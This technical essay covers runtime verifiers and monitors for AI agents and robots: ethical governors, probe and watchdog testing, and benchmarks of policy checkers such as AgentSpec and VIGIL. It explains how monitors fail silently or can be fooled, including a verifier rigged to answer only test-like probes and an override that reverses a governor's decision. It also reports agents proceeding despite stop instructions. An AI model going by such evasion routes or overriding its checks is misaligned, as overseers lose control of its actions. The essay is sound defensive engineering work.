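*Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, restricts the formula to equipment that faces a dangerous event at most once a year. The refund verifier faces fifty violations a day. The downtime figures still hold, since U does not depend on how often violations occur. But in low-demand systems engineers also expect a test to reveal a fault before a dangerous event occurs, and for this HSE says the rate of dangerous events multiplied by the test interval should be far below 1. With fifty violations a day and a probe every ten minutes, the product is about 0.35, so a wrongful refund may well go out before a probe reveals that the verifier has stopped. Probing every minute lowers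 the product to 0.035. For the rule that blocks one decision in 100,000, probing every ten minutes gives 0.0007.

The simple formula also ignores repair time. The 61508 Association's slides on the main international standard for functional safety, *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024), include formulas that add the mean repair time to half the test interval. Repair time adds little to the average gap when tests are weekly but makes up most of it when they run every ten minutes. If an engineer takes 30 minutes to respond and restart the verifier, the average gap grows from 5 minutes to 35 minutes, or about 240 decisions. The shop can avoid most of this increase by having the enforcement point hold all refunds as soon as a probe fails.

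### Diagnostic coverage and imperfect tests

The rate λ counts only the failures that nothing else detects. The standard definition of diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous failures that automatic self-tests detect (Hauge, Lundteigen and colleagues, 2009, *Reliability Prediction Method for Safety Instrumented Systems*, a handbook for the Norwegian oil industry). Suppose the refund verifier stops ten times a year and its heartbeat detects nine of those failures. Coverage is then 90%, which leaves the one silent failure a year in the table. If the true coverage is only 70%, there are three silent failures a year, and the yearly total for every figure in the table triples.

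Designers tend to overestimate coverage. According to Hauge and colleagues, predicted failure rates are often a tenth or less of what operators observe, and optimistic coverage estimates are one possible reason. Another is that manufacturers leave out operating mistakes, such as a technician forgetting to switch a protection back on after maintenance.

Tests are imperfect too. The usual formula assumes that a proof test reveals every hidden failure, which Gabriel, Menck and Hildebrandt (2016), in *Pfd formulae considering imperfect proof tests*, call "overly optimistic for many applications", because a realistic test is often impractical or dangerous. If a test can reveal only a share C of the silent failures, and the rest stay hidden for a longer period L, the formula becomes

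U ≈ C·λT/2 + (1 − C)·λL/2

The equipment maker Yokogawa's *Effects on PFDavg* (2021) uses this form, with L as the lifetime of the system. HSE gives the example of a shutdown valve that has a full test every four years. Without other tests, the valve is unavailable 3.2% of the time. A partial test every three months, which finds only some kinds of failure, lowers this to 1.5%. Running the partial test every hour would lower it only to 1.4%, because the remainder comes from failures that the partial test cannot find.

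The refund shop faces the same limit. Suppose its ten-minute probe can detect 80% of silent failures and only an annual audit finds the rest. With one silent failure a year, the verifier would be stopped without anyone noticing for an average of about 36 days a year, almost entirely because of the 20% of failures the probe misses. Probing more often would barely reduce this. A thorough weekly test that finds the remaining failures would reduce the average to about 17 hours a year, or 7,000 unchecked decisions.

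### What probes miss

A probe may take a different route from real traffic. Hauge and colleagues describe a gas detector that technicians test by feeding gas in through a special port. The detector passes this test even if dirt has blocked the main ports, where gas would enter in a real leak. The Paper Trail's *Gray Failures* (2020) describes probes inside a data centre that report a service as healthy while an overwhelmed firewall keeps its users out. Probing tools such as Google's *Cloudprober* (2018) therefore work at the same layer as a service's users.

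If the shop's tester asks an AI agent for a wrongful refund as a customer would, the language model may refuse by itself. No money goes out, but the request never reaches the verifier, so the verifier has not been tested. The tester should therefore submit the request at the point where the agent's own requests reach the verifier, then check both that the verdict is "block" and that no payment is made. This probe does not test the nightly job, which uses another route.

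Software may also treat probes differently from real cases. A system that stores recent answers could return an earlier verdict for an identical probe without running the rules. Developers sometimes exempt test accounts from certain checks, and an intruder could let the verifier answer only the cases that look like tests. Varying the accounts, amounts and timing of probes makes these problems less likely. Lou and colleagues found that 71% of the failures they studied needed particular conditions or inputs to appear, and they warn that a detector with a different setup or input may miss them.

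Lou and colleagues then reproduced 22 real failures and ran several detectors against them. The programs' built-in heartbeats could not handle such failures. Probes that called internal functions with artificial requests caught three, and four types of added detector, including these probes, together caught 14. The researchers' own method, which regularly runs simplified copies of a program's risky operations, caught 20, but it is less effective when a program returns a wrong answer without an error, as a verifier that approves everything would. Many of the failures that the probes missed were in background functions that no outside request reaches. A verifier's main job is to answer requests, so probes probably work better for verifiers than this result suggests.

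Each probe tests only the rules it breaks. A probe that sends a refund to the wrong account does not test the limit on large refunds, so the shop needs at least one probe per rule. Three probes every ten minutes come to 432 a day, or about 4% extra work for the verifier. Huang and colleagues warn that too much probing can burden a system that is already struggling.

If a language model does the judging, a missed probe may be an ordinary mistake. Suppose a working verifier catches a certain kind of probe 90% of the time. One miss is then weak evidence that the verifier has stopped, but a working verifier would miss three in a row only 0.1% of the time if the misses are independent. Waiting for three misses, however, triples the number of probes needed to detect a stopped verifier.

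*A Warning That Doesn't Block Is a Bug* recommends testing with legitimate cases that must pass as well as forbidden cases that must be blocked. Otherwise a verifier that blocks everything would pass every test. The shop also has to leave probes out of its block-rate figures. A probe sent every ten minutes adds 144 blocks a day to the usual fifty, and while those blocks continue, the block-rate test will not raise an alarm about real refunds.

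### The always-firing alarm

All four signals depend on an alarm system that can also fail silently, as one did in a control room before the 2003 North American blackout. Engineers who use Prometheus, a widely used open-source monitoring program, guard against this with an alarm that is always on. Prometheus Operator's *Watchdog* explains that the alarm should always reach its receiver, and that its absence should alert an external system.

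The watchdog rule in PromLabs' *End-to-End Watchdog Alerts* contains only an expression that is always true, so its alarm is always active. Prometheus evaluates the rule and passes the alarm to the software that distributes alerts, which keeps notifying an outside service. If any of these steps fails, the notifications stop and the outside service pages an engineer. This works like a heartbeat, except that the signal takes the same path as a real alarm.

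The arrangement is common, and Mirantis' product manual *General* lists it among the standard alerts. But it is easy to leave incomplete. *Always Firing Alerts*, from the database company Yellowbrick, describes a default setup that sends the alarm to a "null receiver" to avoid noise, so it generates no notifications. Unless the customer connects an outside service, nobody will be paged when the alarm stops.

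An always-firing alarm tests only the alarm system, but the shop can make it test the verifier too. After each probe, which runs every ten minutes, a small program checks that the verifier blocked the refund and the bank paid nothing, and only then signals the outside service. The signal stops if the verifier, the probing program or the network fails. If the service pages an engineer after two missed signals, it does so within about 20 minutes, or 140 decisions, of any failure that the probe can reveal.

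## Robot experiments with ethical governors

Robotics researchers built ethical-constraint verifiers years before companies used them with language models. Ronald Arkin's group at Georgia Tech completed its ethical governor for autonomous weapons in 2009, with funding from the US Army Research Office. The name refers to the governor on James Watt's steam engine, which kept the engine within safe limits.

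### How Arkin's governor reaches a decision

The governor sits between the robot's control software and its weapons. When the control software proposes a lethal response, the governor goes through four steps:

1. It gathers evidence by turning sensor readings and mission data into short logical statements, such as "the target is inside the kill zone" (the area where the mission permits attacks) or "the target is near a cultural landmark".
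2. It checks the prohibitions, which come from the laws of war and the mission's rules of engagement. If any of them applies, it blocks the response.
3. It checks the obligations, such as "enemy convoys must be engaged". At least one has to apply, so the robot may not fire merely because nothing forbids it.
4. It searches for an effective weapon and release position that would limit harm to civilians and buildings. If every option does more harm than the target's military importance allows, it blocks the response.

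Let F₁, …, Fₘ be the active prohibitions and O₁, …, Oₙ the active obligations. Steps 2 and 3 then require that

not (F₁ or … or Fₘ) and (O₁ or … or Oₙ)

The governor replaces a blocked response with a "null response". In the prototype, the robot then held its fire and continued its mission. The governor also sends the planning software the rules that blocked the response, so that the software can search for another plan, and warns the operator of the possible violation.

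The formula's weakness is that an empty list of prohibitions makes the first half true, so nothing is forbidden, as with the 67 empty safety checks in the first section. If the list of obligations is empty, the second half is false and the robot cannot fire. Every rule in the prototype has an "active" field, and the governor ignores inactive rules. A prohibition that someone deactivated by mistake therefore has the same effect as one that the governor checked and found not to apply.

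Arkin's group tested the governor in a simulator with an unmanned aircraft whose control software proposed attacking every enemy target it identified. In one scenario, enemy soldiers were attending a funeral in a cemetery inside the kill zone. The governor classed the cemetery as a cultural landmark and blocked the attack. In another, a convoy stood near a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a taxi. The governor's rules did not prohibit attacking the convoy itself, and an obligation required the attack. The governor rejected release positions that would damage the hospital or the apartments and approved one that spared both, although it might kill the people in the taxi.

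These scenarios show that the logic gives the intended answer when the facts are correct. The researchers assumed that the aircraft could identify targets accurately despite "the fog of war", and Dennis and Fisher point out that the scenarios supplied the necessary information in advance.

### Overriding the governor

Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, also planned for commanders who want to fire despite a prohibition. Two authorised people, ideally the operator and their immediate superior, would each have to send a separate coded message, and neither could come from the robot. The operator would first see an explanation of every prohibition being overridden and tick each one off. The system would then log the override and immediately notify military lawyers and international authorities.

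The governor would keep checking during the override and show the operator any violations. If there were any, the operator would get a warning and have to pull the trigger a second time to fire. But one operator could immediately stop the robot from firing, without reading any explanation.

This early design for a bypass flag is in some ways stricter than the commercial settings described in the first section. The people on duty can see that the bypass is active and which rules it is breaking, and a record goes to people outside the chain of command that requested the bypass.

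The proposed logic for combining the two decisions is riskier. It uses an "exclusive or", so switching the override on reverses whatever the governor has decided:

| Governor's decision | Override | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do not fire | Off | Cannot fire |
| Do not fire | On | Can fire |
| Fire | Off | Can fire |
| Fire | On | Cannot fire |

Suppose an operator switches the override on to stop an attack. The target then moves next to a hospital, and the governor changes its decision to "do not fire". If the override is still on, the robot can now fire. The same paper also describes setting the permission to fire directly to "false", which would avoid this problem.

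Arkin and colleagues had implemented only part of this system. Their experiment covered mission authorisation before launch. An experimenter played an untrained user, and the software displayed the correct obligations and prohibitions in two scenarios. They also suggested that leaving out the override might be wiser, because the system could then err only by not firing. Arkin told Communications of the ACM that he hoped the message to lawyers would discourage illegal attacks, but he didn't know whether the Defense Department would ever use the system, so there is no field evidence that the warnings or notifications would work.

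### Simulating the consequences of each action

A governor that only vetoes proposed actions cannot prevent harm that results from doing nothing. In *Towards an ethical robot* (2014), Winfield, Blum and Liu tested a different mechanism, the consequence engine, which simulates the robot's possible actions before the robot chooses one.

The experiments used e-pucks, which are small wheeled robots. One robot had the consequence engine, and another played the part of a human heading for a hole. The first robot sensed its surroundings, copied them into an internal simulation and predicted where each of its possible movements would lead, for itself and for the "human". In a typical choice described by the electronics magazine Elektor, moving ahead to the left would take the robot to its goal, while moving ahead to the right would block the other robot's path to the hole. An ethical rule gave priority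 to saving the "human", even when that was worse for the robot.

According to Dennis and Fisher, the engine scored each action by how close it would bring people to danger, the robot to danger, and the robot to its goal. It then took a weighted sum of these scores and selected the action with the highest total.

With one "human" to protect, the robot could give up its own safety to prevent harm. When two headed for the hole at the same time, it sometimes wavered between them and saved neither. The rule resembles Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues note that these laws give a robot no way to choose between two people in danger when it can save only one.

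Winfield (2014), in *On internal models part 2*, avoided claiming that the robot was ethical in a sense an ethicist would accept, but argued that "even minimally ethical robots could be useful". A later version used Nao humanoid robots. *An architecture for ethical robots* (2016) reports four experiments in which an "Ethical Layer", added to an existing robot controller, kept a second humanoid from harm. In the published version of that paper, Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) observed that most earlier work on robot ethics, including Arkin's, had been theoretical or confined to simulation.

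These experiments went further than Arkin's by using physical robots, but their predictions still relied on simple assumptions about where people were going. The method also suits only some kinds of harm. A simulation can predict a collision, but Dennis and Fisher doubt it could establish a risk to someone's free will or to privacy within a family.

### A planner and an ethical black box

The first consequence engine evaluated every movement on a grid. The humanoid version could evaluate only a limited set of options, which the underlying controller generated. If none of these options would have saved the person, the Ethical Layer could at best have chosen the least bad one.

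Bremner and colleagues added a planner to the ethical layer so that it could generate its own options when inaction risked breaking an ethical rule. They also added an "ethical black box", modelled on an aircraft's flight recorder, which logs the layer's operation so that investigators can later reconstruct why the robot acted as it did. They argued that outsiders should have access to such records, since companies with comparable recorders in vehicles had so far let only their own experts see the data.

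People need to see both the raw sensor data and the reasoning that led from it to the robot's decision. Bremner and colleagues therefore wrote the ethical module as explicit rules about the robot's beliefs and goals. An investigator can read which beliefs triggered which rule. This is much harder with a weighted sum and nearly impossible with a neural network.

The black box is designed for use after an accident. It could also reveal that the ethical layer had stopped, since the entries would end while the robot kept moving, but only if someone compared the entries with the robot's movements. The recorder is part of the ethical layer, so one fault could stop both. Investigators would also have to know that nobody had edited the records, a problem that tamper-evident logs address.

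### Formal verification of ethical choices

Explicit rules also let researchers prove properties of a robot's choices, as Dennis's group did for ETHAN, a program for unmanned aircraft in emergencies. A planning system gives ETHAN several possible plans, each labelled with the ethical principles it would violate and the type of collision it might cause. ETHAN ranks the plans by an ethical policy and selects the least bad one.

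The researchers used model checking, which tests whether a required property holds in every possible run of a mathematical model of a program. For ETHAN, one such property was that if the program selects a plan that violates a principle, all the other available plans are worse.

This is a much stronger result than a series of successful tests, but it covers only plan selection. If the planning system labels a dangerous plan as harmless, ETHAN will select the wrong plan even though its selection process is working correctly. Bremner and colleagues write that verification cannot show that an agent always does the right thing, but it can show that "its actions are taken for the right reasons". A program that has stopped also satisfies the property, because it never selects a plan.

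It also matters whether the proof applies to the software that runs on the robot. Researchers also verified the e-puck consequence engine, but they first had to convert its weighted scores into logical rules, so the proof was about the converted version. Bremner and colleagues linked the model checker directly to the code of their ethical module and checked that it obeyed Asimov's laws. They describe their robot controller as the first of its kind with formally verified ethical reasoning. They chose Asimov's laws because they are simple and well known, and did not present them as a workable ethical code.

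### Enforcing social and ethical rules in a care robot

*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar approach to a robot that helps diabetic patients in a rehabilitation centre. The system, SLEEC@run.time, enforces social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural rules while the robot works. Under one of its nine rules, if a patient asks for food outside mealtimes, the robot must explain why the patient cannot eat yet. If the patient's glucose level is low, the robot must instead provide an approved snack and inform a nurse.

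Enforcement runs in a loop with four stages:

- The monitor reads data such as the glucose level from the patient's smartwatch and converts them into conditions such as "low glucose".
- In the analysis stage, a formal model of the rules determines which of them apply.
- In the planning stage, the same model returns the required actions.
- The executor translates these into tasks for the robot, which override the tasks it had already planned.

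The main test used 750 cases with randomly chosen conditions. A small wheeled robot stood in for the care robot, and the enforcement software ran on a separate computer connected by Wi-Fi. The system returned the expected actions in all 750 cases. The robot received its instructions an average of 76.1 milliseconds after conditions changed, and within 93 milliseconds in 99% of cases. By the rule of three from the previous section, the error rate on similar random cases is probably below 0.4%.

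In a further 5,500 tests with artificial rule sets, evaluation time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses. A set about as large as a published set of 39 rules for an autonomous car took about 15 milliseconds to evaluate, so speed is unlikely to be a reason for leaving such a component out.

But the expected answers came from the rules themselves, and the test program simulated the robot's sensors, so the perfect score shows only that the software follows its rules as written. It does not show that the robot would recognise a distressed patient. De Sanctis and colleagues also consulted four academic experts about the rules. One contributed a missing rule for patients who complain of being tired, which suggests that a rule set can easily have gaps.

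They also demonstrated a single rule on ARI, a real humanoid robot. That prototype did not yet support time limits, so it could not have enforced, for example, the rule that the robot must alert a nurse if it fails to wake a sleeping patient within five minutes.

Exceptions to an ethical rule can also cause problems if a faulty sensor triggers them. *A Process to Enforce Ethical Requirements of Autonomous Systems at Runtime* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for a firefighting drone. When its camera starts, the drone sounds an alarm, but if a person is nearby it flies home instead. If the temperature is also above 35°C, which suggests a fire, the rule requires nothing. If the temperature sensor were stuck at 40°C, the drone would therefore never have to fly home when someone was nearby, even though the enforcement software was applying the rule correctly.

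### A language-based governor for robot arms

Another recent design uses a learned model as the judge. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut (2026), in *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control*, trained a small language model on ETHICS, a dataset of short descriptions of acceptable and unacceptable actions. Their governor reads a description of the robot arm's next task and calculates a risk score:

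R = 0.6p + 0.2(1 − m) + 0.2v

Here p is the model's estimated probability that the task is unsafe, m is the larger of its safe and unsafe probabilities, and v is the variance of those two probabilities. If R reaches a threshold, the arm moves to a safe position instead of carrying out the task, similar to the fallback in runtime assurance.

The second and third terms are meant to account for uncertainty, but with only two categories, all three terms depend on p, and R always rises when p rises. A threshold on R therefore blocks exactly the same tasks as some threshold on p alone. R also cannot exceed 0.7, even if the model assigns a 100% probability that a task is unsafe. With a threshold of 0.8, the governor would score every task but never stop the arm.

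The classifier was right in about 73% of 2,782 test cases, which appear to be the fifth of the dataset held back from training. It missed 419 of 1,285 unacceptable actions (33%) and wrongly flagged 324 of 1,497 acceptable ones (22%). During training, its error on the training examples fell almost to zero while its error on other examples roughly tripled, a sign that it was memorising the training examples. The classifier misses too many unacceptable actions for the governor to be a conservative safety filter, as Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut describe it.

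The complete governor was tested on simulated task descriptions. It evaluates the intention behind a task, while other systems detect physical hazards. For example, "Move the box to the table" is a harmless description even if someone's hand is in the way.

### What happens if a governor stops

These experiments all examined how a governor behaves while it is running. None measured whether anyone would notice if it had stopped, and judging by the designs, people often would not.

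De Sanctis and colleagues report that most changes in conditions require no intervention, and that the care robot continues its tasks without delay in those cases. If the Wi-Fi connection failed, the robot would receive no instructions and could carry on in the same way. A patient with low glucose might then ask for food without the nurse hearing about it. Staff could test for this failure by feeding in a false low-glucose reading and confirming that the alert arrives.

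Arkin's group later adapted its governor to conversations between caregivers and patients with Parkinson's disease, who may lose control of their facial muscles, making their expressions hard to read. That version intervenes only if it detects signs of trouble, such as raised voices, so it would treat every conversation as calm if its microphone failed.

ETHAN would be even harder to monitor through its normal output because, like a rule that rarely blocks anything, its ethical reasoning would rarely affect that output. Its designers assumed that the aircraft's routine decisions were already acceptable and used ethical reasoning only in exceptional circumstances.

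Arkin's weapon governor sends messages to a gateway that releases or blocks each attack. It sends a suppression message when an attack is forbidden and a permission when it is allowed. The published design does not specify what the gateway does if neither message arrives, so the gateway could be fail-closed (it waits for a permission) or fail-open (it fires unless it receives a suppression message). Both versions would have passed the cemetery test.

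### A separate governor or ethics throughout the system

The designs also differ in how much of a robot's behaviour the ethical component controls. Alves, Dennis and Fisher, in *An Agent-based architecture with support to Ethical Decisions*, distinguish a governor module, which constrains the rest of the system, from a global ethical system, in which ethical reasoning is part of every decision.

One design for autonomous cars uses a separate ethical agent, partly so that the agent could later supervise several cars at once. Separation also keeps the ethical component small enough to verify, and it lets developers add a governor to an existing robot and change the rules without rewriting the robot's other software.

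Making the ethical layer a separate component does not guarantee that it controls what the system does. In the design by Alves and colleagues, which they had not yet implemented, the ethical agent only sends recommendations, and the driving software may dismiss them. Researchers have also warned that someone could alter a separate ethical layer.

The main argument for a global system is that a veto comes too late to shape the available options. In the humanoid experiments, the underlying controller had to account for ethics implicitly, because it selected the options that the Ethical Layer evaluated. Ethics can also affect what information a robot needs. Dennis and Fisher give the example of a home robot whose owner smokes. The robot might first ask whether the owner knows the risks and, if so, not raise the matter again. A governor that examined only finished proposals would never prompt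 that question.

Whether to use a governor or build ethical reasoning into the robot's planning depends largely on the type of rule. A governor is well suited to prohibitions on recognisable acts, such as attacking a hospital or sharing a patient's data without consent. Duties to help, to ask or to notice require ethical reasoning earlier, when the robot forms its plans. The two approaches are compatible, and *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009) recommends both suppressing unethical behaviour after the robot proposes it and designing ethical constraints into the behaviour from the start.

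Ethical governors also fail differently from systems that use ethical principles to choose actions directly. Dennis and Fisher describe one such system, GenEth, which learned from ethicists' judgements how to weigh competing duties. In a simulated Nao robot, it chose among six actions, including reminding a patient to take medication and recharging the robot's battery. If GenEth crashed, the robot could not choose its next action and would probably stand still, which people would notice. A subtler fault, such as giving too little weight to harm, would be harder to find because there is no separate verdict to compare with the robot's actions. A governor provides one, and if it is fail-closed, its crash is just as visible as GenEth's.

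## Benchmark tests of policy checkers for language-model agents

A language-model agent is easier to govern than Arkin's aircraft in one respect, because its actions are tool calls written out with named arguments, which a verifier can read without sensors. Since 2025, researchers have tested verifiers for agents, which they often call policy checkers or runtime monitors, on hundreds of runs at a time. Many apply written rules, while others use a trained classifier or a second language model.

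### One refund call through the cycle

Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, describe the basic procedure as an intercept-evaluate-commit cycle. Let s be the current state of the system, as far as the policy is concerned, and t the tool call that the agent proposes. The verifier holds the call and works out the state that would follow:

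s′ = Δ(s, t)

If the policy then returns "allow" for s′, the tool runs and s′ becomes the current state. If it returns "block", the verifier discards s′, keeps s and gives the agent a reason.

Suppose the refund shop limits the total refunded on an order to £100 unless a person approves more. The agent has refunded £70 and proposes another £60. The second refund is under the limit by itself, but it would bring the total to £130, and no person has approved that. The verifier blocks the call, so the total stays at £70, and returns a message that refunds above £100 need approval. The agent asks a member of staff, the approval is added to the state, and the same call then passes.

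That last step fails if the verifier treats a blocked attempt as a permanent violation, because it would then refuse the corrected request too, as Ferrando (2026) points out in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*. The verifier should log the attempt but base its next decision on what was actually paid and approved. It also has to check and release each payment in one uninterrupted step. Otherwise, if two copies of the agent each propose a £60 refund at the same time on an order with no earlier refunds, the verifier projects a total of £60 for each call and passes both, although together they exceed the limit.

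### AgentSpec: rules about the next action

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, designed a small language for writing such rules. A rule consists of a trigger, a set of predicates and an enforcement action. The trigger is an event, such as a tool call that is about to run or the end of the task. The predicates are true-or-false tests. If all of them are true, AgentSpec stops the agent, asks the user, carries out a preset action or has the language model reconsider. In one example, an agent can send money to the user's family freely but needs confirmation for any other recipient. The shop's first rule would look like this:

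- Trigger: the agent is about to issue a refund.
- Predicate: the receiving account is not the account that paid.
- Action: stop.

The predicates describe the violation, so a predicate wrongly stuck at "false" disables the rule without raising an error. The renamed amount field in the first section would disable the rule for large refunds in this way.

Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on three kinds of agent, using rules they wrote by hand from descriptions of the risks. The first was a programming agent that received 750 risky instructions in 25 categories. It tried to run code in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of those programs, or 79%. The rules flagged nothing in two categories because the programs did not contain the flaw the instructions asked for. Without those categories, the rules flagged 91%, in line with the paper's claim of over 90%. They flagged only three of 25 programs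 in the category for side-channel weaknesses, which let secrets leak indirectly.

AgentSpec required a human decision on flagged programs. The researchers acted as the user and let 17% of these programs run because they judged them harmless. The test used only risky instructions, so it does not measure how often the rules would interrupt ordinary programming.

The second agent controlled a household robot. Without AgentSpec, it carried out dangerous tasks, such as pouring water onto a laptop, at rates of up to 79% depending on the category. AgentSpec reduced the rate to zero in all ten categories, but the share of safe tasks the agent completed also fell, from 58.6% to 54.3%. The third agent drove a simulated car. With AgentSpec, it obeyed the traffic rules in all eight scenarios where it had previously broken them. The checks added only milliseconds.

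These results depend heavily on who writes the rules. Rules written by OpenAI's o1 model stopped 87% of the risky code, but they caught only 71% of the robot's hazards and prevented violations in only five of the eight driving scenarios.

### VIGIL: rules about the whole run

Some violations are invisible in any single call. In a run described by Li and colleagues, an agent processed dashcam video for a self-driving car. One step estimated the camera's own motion, and another used that estimate to mark moving objects. Every call was valid and the final file passed its format check, but the agent had skipped a separate check of the motion estimate that the specification required before anything used it.

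Their monitor, VIGIL, turns the run into a list of events, each with an action, named arguments, a success or failure status and part of the output. Its rules can forbid an event, require one event before or after another, or tie two events to the same value. At the shop, a rule could say that a refund to account x must follow a successful ownership check on the same account x. For every refund event e in the run, this requires that

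e is a refund to x ⇒ some earlier event e′ is a successful ownership check on x

VIGIL gives the recorded events and this condition to a logic solver, a program that determines whether a set of statements can all be true together. If the agent checked account 4 but is about to refund account 7, these statements contradict each other. The solver identifies the refund as the event that breaks the rule, and VIGIL blocks it. A language model translates the written policy into rules beforehand but does not judge whether an event breaks them.

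Li and colleagues compared VIGIL with AgentSpec, with Progent, which permits only listed tool calls, and with Claude Opus 4.6 as a judge of the whole run. Their main test used 152 recorded runs, of which 72 broke a policy and 80 did not. They added runs from two existing benchmarks, AgentDojo (introduced in the first section) and SafeAgentBench (which covers household robots). The table gives the share of violations each system caught, followed by the share of harmless runs it flagged.

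| Verifier | Main test | AgentDojo | SafeAgentBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 96%, 10% | 99%, 11% | 94%, 1% |
| AgentSpec | 47%, 15% | 97%, 12% | 93%, 1% |
| Progent | 56%, 59% | 95%, 15% | Not tested |
| Model as judge | 67%, 6% | 99%, 10% | 90%, 14% |

VIGIL's advantage is large only in the main test, where many violations depend on the order of events or on a value passed from one step to another. In the other two benchmarks, a single call is usually enough to identify a violation, and AgentSpec does almost as well. VIGIL's designers also assembled the main test and ran the rival systems, so an independent comparison might show a smaller gap.

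The main test also has a far higher share of violations than most real traffic. Nearly half of its runs were violations, and 90% of VIGIL's alarms were correct. At the refund shop only 0.5% of runs are violations, so with the same error rates fewer than one block in twenty would be correct. The shop's rules are simpler than most of those in the test and would probably cause fewer false blocks, but the false-block rate would have to fall to about 0.5% for half of the blocks to be correct.

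VIGIL takes an average of 4.38 seconds per run, of which the solver takes only 0.27 seconds. The language model spends nearly all the rest translating the policy, and an operator could store and reuse that translation. The total time hardly grows with the length of the run.

In a further study, Li and colleagues applied VIGIL to 216 runs with published instruction packages for agents, from companies including NVIDIA and Databricks. They confirmed 34 of its 44 alarms. In one run, the instructions told the agent to stop immediately if a command-line program was missing or out of date. The agent went ahead with its commands even though its version check had not returned the required result. The researchers had replaced the outside programs with stand-ins that only logged each call, so the study shows what VIGIL would have blocked, but not how it performs in live use.

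### AgenticRV: several monitors at one gate

Different rules can require different kinds of monitor. Ferrando's system, AgenticRV, passes each monitor only the events and fields it needs, translates the monitors' outputs into common verdicts such as "permit" and "reject", and combines them according to a policy.

Ferrando tested two monitors on an agent that responds to computer incidents, using seven scripted sequences with 34 tool calls, six of them unsafe. One monitor checked timing: a repair needed an approval within the last six recorded steps and a backup point within the last three. The other checked the destination and content of outgoing reports. Each monitor alone missed two unsafe calls, but together they stopped all six and blocked none of the 28 safe ones. The timing monitor relied on a label to tell whether a report contained a secret, so it missed a mislabeled report, which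 the other monitor caught by checking the text.

These are small, constructed tests, and no language model chose the actions in them. In a separate demonstration, a small language model drove four runs. Three of the runs contained a violation, and the timing monitor stopped all three violations.

The framework added little delay. A simple workflow took 0.22 milliseconds without it, 0.92 with the instrumentation and 1.33 with one monitor attached. That monitor returned its result immediately, so a real one would add its own computing time.

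The timing monitor counts steps, so its verdict depends on which events reach it. Ferrando warns that if someone filters out routine diagnostic events to reduce the workload, an old approval will appear more recent than it is. The monitor would continue to run normally but might permit a repair that it should block.

### Trained classifiers and model judges

A trained classifier estimates the probability that a text is harmful and blocks the text if that probability exceeds a threshold the developer chooses. A lower threshold catches more violations but blocks more harmless texts. The first Llama Guard, from 2023, was an early example. Its successor, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of the violations in AgentDojo in the 2026 test described in the first section.

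The much larger general-purpose model in VIGIL's comparison caught 99%, but the two studies scored AgentDojo differently, so the gap is only a rough guide. AgentDojo suits such a judge because many of its violations are conflicts of meaning, for example when an email contains instructions to do something the user never asked for. The judge did worse on the main test, missing 24 of 72 violations, which Li and colleagues attribute to its lack of a formal way to check the order of events. It also flagged the fewest harmless runs of any system there, five of 80.

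Rules can compare account numbers, totals and the order of events exactly, but only if their author expected the case and the verifier receives the relevant facts. Progent flagged 47 harmless runs in the main test because its lists of permitted calls omitted some safe commands. VIGIL missed a case in which a script created an unencrypted archive and deleted the original file without the required check in between. Both steps happened inside the script, so VIGIL received only one tool call. It also raised a false alarm when the language model left out the word "bulk" while translating a rule about bulk calendar changes.

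The refund shop would therefore do best to check accounts and amounts with written rules, and to use a trained model only to judge messages about customers' legal rights.

### Combining uncertain answers

A rule may also depend on a classifier's output. Suppose an agent is about to send a text to an outside service, and a rule forbids sending text that draws on confidential messages. A classifier gives one of the source messages a 45% chance of being confidential and another a 25% chance. With a threshold of 50%, the verifier treats both as harmless and allows the call. But the chance that at least one is confidential is 59% if the two are independent, and could be as high as 70% if they are not.

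Solko-Breslin and colleagues keep the probabilities and calculate the highest risk consistent with them. For two events with probabilities a and b, the limits are

P(A and B) ≤ min(a, b)

P(A or B) ≤ min(1, a + b)

In one example, an agent removes sensitive data from a file, combines the result with a second file and sends it to a supplier. The first file is sensitive with probability 0.9, the removal tool fails with probability 0.1, and the second file is sensitive with probability 0.2. The risk of sending sensitive data is at most 0.1 from the first file and at most 0.3 in total. Assuming these events are independent gives a total of 0.272, so a policy that blocks at 0.3 would let the message through.

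The independence assumption can be badly wrong. If a removal tool misses a name once, it will miss it again on a second pass, so running the tool twice doesn't reduce a failure rate of 10% to 1%.

Calculating the worst-case risk exactly requires considering every combination of facts, and the number of combinations doubles with each additional fact. Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore track only single facts and pairs of facts. They proved that the resulting estimate is never below the exact worst-case risk. It can be higher, which may lead to unnecessary blocks.

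The tests covered 197 sequences of computer commands, 377 agent runs and six programs for analysing leaks from cryptographic software, but left out the more complex agent cases because the exact answer could not be computed. With a risk limit of 20%, the method blocked every unsafe command sequence and no safe ones. A monitor that applied a threshold to each fact separately caught 72% of the unsafe sequences, and one that assumed the facts were independent caught 60%. The average delay was 0.22 seconds for the command sequences, 0.30 seconds for the agent runs and 1.9 seconds for the cryptographic programs.

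The method was guaranteed a perfect detection score, because a case counted as unsafe if its exact worst-case risk was above the limit, and the method's estimate can never be lower than that risk. The researchers generated the classifier's probabilities at random for the first two benchmarks. The results show that the method combines uncertain answers well, but they don't show whether a real classifier's probabilities are accurate.

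They suggest estimating such probabilities by testing the classifier on labelled examples and using a cautious upper limit on its failure rate. If the shop's classifier missed five of 100 misleading messages, the observed rate would be 5%, but the upper limit at 95% confidence would be about 10%. Using this limit also assumes that attackers cannot make the classifier fail more often than it did in the test.

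Long runs are also difficult to check. If an agent combines twenty files, each with a 5% chance of being sensitive, the chance that at least one is sensitive is 64% if the risks are independent, but 100% in the worst case. The verifier would then block nearly everything unless it had more information about how the risks were related.

### What happens when the verifier fails

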